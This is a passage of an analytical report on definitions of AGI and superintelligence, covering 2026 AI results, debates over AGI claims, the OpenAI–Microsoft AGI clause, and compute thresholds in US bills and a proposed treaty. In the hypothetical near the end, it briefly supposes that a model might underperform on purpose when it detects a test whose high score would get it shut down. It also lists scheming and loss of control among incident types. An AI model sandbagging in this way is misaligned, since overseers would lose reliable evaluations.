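A month earlier, on 26 October, OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), but said that the earlier human work it rests on had not received proper credit. The proof settles half of another Millennium Prize problem, and the other half,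 the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

Anthropic's main results in cryptography concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Engineers are adopting codes based on lattice problems because they expect quantum computers to break older codes. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026), the company published four papers on 30 November on results found by an internal Claude model. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack.

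The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. For example, on a problem of size 1,000, an exponential method might take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, while a quasi-polynomial one might take about 10³⁰. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the current US standards, though it expects the attack to improve.

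In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that experts had reviewed for two years. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

One expert working with an AI did what the whole field of mathematics had failed to do on the Riemann hypothesis. That is comparable to the standard Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, which is to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, but the definitions require this kind of performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is why nobody counts AlphaFold as superintelligent, even though it also surpassed a whole research field at one task.

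The published results also only partly show how good the models are at research. Companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely report how many the models tried and failed to solve. Most of these results are proofs that software can check, so a model can make many bad attempts and still deliver a correct proof.

### Professional work and ordinary failures

AI has also done large projects outside mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI converted Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also cite AI that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted the repairs, all without human help.

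OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after delaying it for extra safety tests. It was the first model the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI says Astra can also lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city and draft a tax return. Fried cautioned that it remained to be seen whether Astra could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

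This caution was warranted. In Epoch AI's November test, which used its own staff's work, even Astra's successor fell short of the standard expected of employees. Epoch AI chose tasks it needed done, rather than the ones OpenAI had selected to advertise.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has used Astra in his own work. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This criticism is serious if AGI has to match great scientists, but much less so if it has to match the median person, who can't do most of what Goertzel does.

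Models still do worse than ordinary adults at some easy tasks. Reading an analogue clock was one of them in the 2026 AI Index, though newer models may have improved. Their weakness at learning on the job is more important. A new employee who hears on Monday that a client hates phone calls will probably remember it months later. Most language models do not change as they work, so they depend on notes or rereading old conversations. This works for a day-long project, but becomes harder when a job involves thousands of small lessons that nobody wrote down.

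Physical work is harder to judge, because the best language models and the best robots are mostly separate systems. Elon Musk said on an earnings call on 21 October that Tesla was not yet really using any advanced AI in its humanoid robots (문, 2026, *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, in Korean). Clumsy robots count against AI under OpenAI's charter, because nursing, building and cleaning are all economically valuable work, but not under definitions that cover only cognitive tasks.

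### The argument that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They concluded that "by reasonable standards" AI was already generally intelligent. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as accepting that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they thought that people clearly have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

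Chen and colleagues argued that critics demand more of machines than of people. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we still call them intelligent when they misremember things or know no physics. A critic who expects a machine to make no mistakes, or to match the best expert in every field, is denying that it is AGI because it falls short of superintelligence. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, a post about their commentary, also observes that definitions of AGI now often imply perfection.

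Some critics set the standard this high. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, while learning and reasoning "much better than us". Such a machine would be well past AGI on most definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, said in the same article that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI.

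Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, raised a different objection after Astra's release. He said he was sure that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. If he is right, Astra fails any definition that requires AI to match people at every ordinary task, but it could still meet one that requires only most tasks.

In a reply to the *Nature* commentary, posted in the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a table that listed a good answer to every possible typed question. A machine that looked up its answers in the table would pass any written test, but nobody would think it was intelligent. Maudlin concluded that it matters how a system produces its answers, and that it isn't biased to trust good answers more when they come from a person.

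This is a strong objection to the claim that AI is intelligent, but a weaker one to the claim that it is AGI, because most definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do. It still matters for testing, because nobody can test every task, and good results on some tasks are better evidence of wider ability in a person than in a machine that works very differently.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues were inconsistent in defining general intelligence by what humans can do while treating the requirement of a body as a bias towards humans. As they said, an alien that could communicate only by radio might be very intelligent, but it could not do the human tasks that involve controlling a body.

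They also argued that slow learning does not make a system less intelligent, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one year. This is true of skill at chess, but learning quickly is also a cognitive ability, and most jobs require it. Elisa Freschi objected that language models need far more data than a child does, which she took as a sign that they learn differently.

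A third dispute was over whether general intelligence requires autonomy. Chen and colleagues compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked but could still be intelligent. Will Conner replied that general intelligence might plausibly require forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison did not show otherwise. The 2023 Google DeepMind scale avoids this dispute by rating autonomy separately, while the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous".

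The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objected that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because general intelligence can mean breadth alone. Chen and colleagues made a good case that today's models are broad, but showing that the models match the median person at most tasks requires task-by-task comparisons with people, and very few of these exist for everyday work.

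If breadth is enough for AGI, it arrived years ago. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in 2023, because language models could already do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks even the first language models were general, though they were barely articulate.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler thought AGI had become a marketing term.

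Brockman did not say which definition Astra met. He predicted that in a few years people would date AGI to about this time. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compared this to dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked most of what phones do now. Bauschard's verdict was "Proto-AGI", because he thought the public evidence did not yet show human-level ability across the full range of real life, or better-than-human performance at most economically valuable work.

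Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Open Magazine's *Jensen Huang says ‘AGI has arrived’ after OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that Nvidia supplies the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

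Brockman also promoted Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Walsh told Information Age that the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions as well as its claim. The company has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant, and smarter at what. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, it is just as hard to show that Astra is not AGI, so her argument supports withholding judgement.

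### How "superintelligence" became a brand name

While OpenAI was announcing AGI, other companies and the US government were already using the term "superintelligence". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out a vision of "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. In August 2026 he published an essay arguing that superintelligence should reach as many people and businesses as possible, according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* (2026).

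On 29 September, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as AI, so the name is not evidence of how capable any system is.

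The order does not bind private companies, but Trump wrote on 8 October that the White House would regard anyone who kept saying "artificial intelligence" as an enemy, according to 문. SpaceX switched to "SI" in its next quarterly report. Microsoft kept "AI" on its earnings call but used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders that described the company as entering the SI era. The chief executives of Amazon and Alphabet continued to say "AI".

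문 reports the view that Trump's pressure caused the change. EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026) is more cautious and notes that no available record connects the order to Musk's or Zuckerberg's choice of words. Zuckerberg's wording predates the order by more than a year, so it cannot have started there. Political pressure seems a more likely explanation for Microsoft's letter, since the company kept the old term elsewhere.

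Amanda Caswell objected in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* (Tom's Guide) that calling something "super" does not make it so, and that people should expect evidence first. Calling every AI product superintelligent would also leave people without a word for a system that outperforms the best experts at nearly everything. People who expect such a system soon still place it in the future. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

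### Verdicts under the main definitions

Hendrycks and colleagues have the most precise test of AGI, but their website gives no score for any 2026 model. The latest scores there are 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Those models came out 29 months apart, so the score rose by about one point a month. At that pace, the best models would now score a little over 70% and would reach 100% in early 2029.

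Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and progress in 2026 may well have been faster. But the total score also depends on long-term memory storage, where Hendrycks and colleagues found especially serious weaknesses, and improvement in mathematics would not make up for them.

Whether today's best models have reached AGI is hardest to judge when the standard is the median person. On written tests, they would beat the median adult at most tasks, and by a wide margin at many. They have probably reached AGI in this sense if each type of task counts equally, but probably not if the tasks have to include months of work in one job and the learning that involves. The table therefore lists this definition as disputed.

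Unreleased models could change some of these verdicts. They are more likely to change the disputed ones than those on superintelligence, because the reported results come from a few fields and superintelligence has to cover nearly every field.

| Definition | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence as breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Language models handle an open-ended range of tasks |
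| AGI: the median human at most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Disputed | Models beat most people on written tests but learn poorly on the job |
| Competent AGI: the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Disputed | Expert results in mathematics and programming, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees |
| Minimal AGI: typical human cognitive tasks (Legg) | Not met | Models have failed at ordinary tasks such as reading clocks, and nobody has reported a months-long search that found no failures |
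| AGI: a well-educated adult in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met | The highest published score is 57%, though 2026 models have no score |
| AGI: most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met | People still do most physical work, and much office work, better |
| AGI: expert level at nearly all non-physical work, including projects that last months (METR) | Not met | Models still need frequent human guidance on long projects |
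| Full AGI: top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks (Aguirre) | Not met | AI matches or beats top experts in only some fields |
| AGI: the full range of human cognition (Hassabis) | Not met | No AI has passed his Einstein test |
| Powerful AI: better than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields (Amodei) | Not met | The strongest results are concentrated in mathematics and computing |
| Superintelligence: much better than the best human brains in nearly every field (Bostrom, 1998) | Not met | Ordinary professionals still outperform AI at many tasks |
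| ASI: better than large groups of experts at virtually all tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Not met | AI has arguably done this on a few problems, with human help on the best-known one |

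## What happens when contracts and laws use the two terms?

Researchers can disagree for years about whether a system is AGI, but when a contract or law depends on the answer, someone has to decide, often to another party's disadvantage. In this section, "AGI" and "superintelligence" have the meanings given in the document under discussion.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, part of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on AGI not having arrived. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", as Willison (2026) records in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The licence would exclude AGI itself, in keeping with OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

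The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses the same definition but refers to "systems". Read literally, the charter's definition could cover a collection of specialised programs, while the contract's requires a single system. Neither text specifies which humans AGI must outperform.

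VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by applying a definition with no agreed test.

A later agreement, from 2023, seems to have protected Microsoft against this. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, and that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the requirement about valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit until 2029.

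The profit test makes sense as a financial term, because Microsoft would not lose the technology before it could repay investors in full. But the test is a poor measure of intelligence, since a chatbot with a billion users and a profit of $1 per user per month would earn $100 billion in a little over eight years without getting any smarter. The reported wording also required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them.

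METR lists the profit test beside another economic definition, world economic growth of 10% a year, which it attributes to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. An economy growing that fast doubles in about seven years. Growth is easier to observe than intelligence, but only after it has happened.

In his complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, Musk asked a court to decide whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's next models met the definition of AGI and were therefore outside Microsoft's licence. In May 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the trial left the status of GPT-4 undecided.

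### The expert panel, and the end of the clause

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. Six months later, they removed AGI from the main terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
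| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI's board decide alone, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The same article put OpenAI's payments at roughly 20% of revenue. At that rate, if OpenAI's annual revenue were $50 billion, a verdict that came a year later would cost it $10 billion. Both companies therefore had a large stake in how the experts read a phrase like "most economically valuable work".

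*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a definition of AGI written by a company with a stake in the outcome to a safety standard written by the firm that must follow it. The panel made the verdict more independent, but the companies still controlled the terms for reaching it.

Another part of the October agreement relied on computing power. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies said were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The companies could hardly have relied on a verdict on AGI here, because the rule had to apply while the model was still being built.

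Both chief executives had already played down the term. The Decoder notes that Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and that Nadella had dismissed companies' self-declared AGI milestones. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came. Postponing the definition would be strange in a contract, though it is harmless for a research goal.

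On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later, the companies amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 27 April announcement that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

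Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, both took these words to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. They are clearly right about the payments, but the April announcement doesn't mention the research methods, so a verdict on AGI might still affect those until 2030. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision, but Microsoft had already lost its exclusive rights under the April terms.

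The companies had dropped a condition that nobody could check and used dates and a sum of money instead. When Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era" in September 2026, the amount OpenAI owed Microsoft did not change. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March, the panel would have had to rule on the declaration.

### A ban defined by capability

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI.

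This wording is close to Bostrom's 1998 definition, with "significantly" in place of "much". "All humans" could again mean every individual or humanity working together. The ambiguity would matter in a criminal trial, but it matters little in a public statement, because people can oppose building superintelligence without agreeing on exactly what qualifies.

A harder problem for anyone turning the statement into law is that it would prohibit *development*, while the definition describes only the finished system. A company developing superintelligence has a model that falls short and a plan for a larger one, which it may sincerely believe will fall short too. A regulator would need some way to decide which training runs are attempts at superintelligence.

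### What American bills measure

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the US Congress, defines superintelligence but uses computing power to decide which developers it covers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require the most powerful AI developers to submit their models before putting them on the market.

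The text published by the U.S. Congress defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. This prevents an official from extending the law to small companies without Congress's approval, but it also means that an outdated threshold could remain until Congress acts.

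Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation, summarises the bill's definition of "artificial superintelligence" as covering AI capable of long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. "Superhuman" could mean better than the average person or better than the best. A developer can tell whether it must take part in the programme without settling this, because that depends on the number of operations.

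The bill also defines an "adverse AI incident", which includes a loss-of-control scenario, a risk that a foreign adversary will turn the system into a weapon, and a threat to critical infrastructure. Congress Docket also lists scheming behaviour. A system could cause several of these incidents without being superintelligent.

Three proposals from 2026 also focus on the risks of particular models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A regulator would have to judge whether a model was dangerous or advanced, which is difficult, but probably wouldn't have to judge whether it was superintelligent.

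The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would require a measure of capability, but not a line between AGI and superintelligence, because they can apply at any level. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, much longer than the few months AI took to go from average to top performance in programming contests. None of the three was law in early December 2026.

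### Why a treaty against superintelligence counts operations

In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe a superintelligence built too early could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and leading models had already passed it.

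If the first superintelligence could be catastrophic, a test that identifies it after training comes too late. The treaty therefore needs something that inspectors can measure beforehand and that rivals can verify without trusting each other. American and Chinese officials would probably keep arguing about whether a secret model was better than the best humans, but they can count chips. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and large numbers of them need buildings and a lot of electricity.

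The total for a training run is simple to calculate:

*C* = *n* × *s* × *t*

*C* is the number of operations, *n* the number of chips, *s* the useful operations each chip performs per second and *t* the time in seconds. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. A thousand of them would reach the treaty's limit in 29 days, and 100,000 would reach the bill's threshold in the same time. Sixteen would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit. This helps explain why the draft requires monitoring only for groups of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which exempts most ordinary chip owners.

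Limits based on counting operations weaken as developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could make their agreement less effective, so they would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. Inspectors can't identify such research by counting operations. Somebody would have to judge where a line of research leads, so the treaty still needs the concept of superintelligence even though its main limit doesn't.

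### One system under both approaches

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The finished model beats every human at 85% of cognitive tasks but learns poorly on the job, and the company says the model is not superintelligent because 85% is not "essentially all".

If a law copied the wording of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, any court case would begin after the model existed. Experts for each side would disagree about which tasks to count and whether the best humans had taken the tests under fair conditions. The model might do badly on purpose if it could tell it was being tested and that a high score would get it shut down. Musk's suit took 21 months from its filing in federal court to the jury's decision about a deadline.

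The company would know from its plans that the model would need testing under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The treaty would bar the company from starting the run, which is 300 times the limit. Both rules would apply even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | Before the system exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, original version | OpenAI's board | Its own judgement of the system's abilities | No |
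| AGI clause, October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Unclear | No |
| A law using the Statement's wording | Probably a regulator or court | Comparisons with the best humans | Only by forecasting its abilities |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill's testing duty | The Department of Energy | Operations used in training | Largely, from the planned size of the run |
| MIRI researchers' treaty | The countries in the coalition | Chips and planned operations | Yes |

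Suppose a second company has better algorithms and produces an identical model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The model is as dangerous as the first, but the company would not have to submit it for testing because it falls below the bill's threshold. The treaty would still prohibit it, since 5 × 10²⁵ is 50 times the treaty's limit. A third company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can only forecast the weather. The bill would require tests that are hardly necessary, and the treaty would have to exempt the model. A definition based on capability would treat all three models correctly, provided that someone could apply it in time.

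### Is a capability definition worth having?

The main argument for a capability definition is that it describes what people are worried about, which a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations does not. A company can stay below a limit on operations by improving its algorithms, but it can't avoid a well-applied capability definition without building a less capable system. A capability definition also needs fewer revisions as chips and training methods change.

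Vagueness alone is not a decisive objection either. Courts apply phrases like "reasonable care" every day, and their decisions gradually make the meaning clearer. This works because most cases of carelessness do little harm, and a wrong verdict in one can guide the next. But there might be no series of cases about superintelligence. If the people who want it banned are right about the danger, the first mistake could leave no chance to correct it. That is a much stronger reason than vagueness to prefer a limit that takes effect early.

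Driving laws use both approaches. They set a speed limit, and they also make dangerous driving an offence at any speed. Some safe drivers break the limit, but police can enforce it before anyone crashes. The broader offence covers people who drive dangerously within the limit, such as a driver who weaves across the road at 30 miles an hour. For AI, a compute threshold could decide which models receive scrutiny, and tests of specific abilities could decide what happens to them. The tests would also have to cover some models below the threshold, or the second company's model would avoid scrutiny.

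A threshold also needs a stated purpose, so that whoever revises it knows which way to move it. If training becomes 100 times as efficient, a law that mentions only 10²⁶ operations gives officials no reason to lower the number, unless it also states its aim of preventing systems that no human can match or control. The aim can be vague, because officials would use it to choose the next number, not to convict anybody.

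Countries that build no leading models have a further reason to care about definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a country's capacity to challenge, apply and revise a definition that others wrote. A government that writes "AGI, as declared by its developer" into its laws gives up that capacity. It would keep more control by requiring developers to disclose their training compute and test results, which its own officials could judge if they had the expertise.
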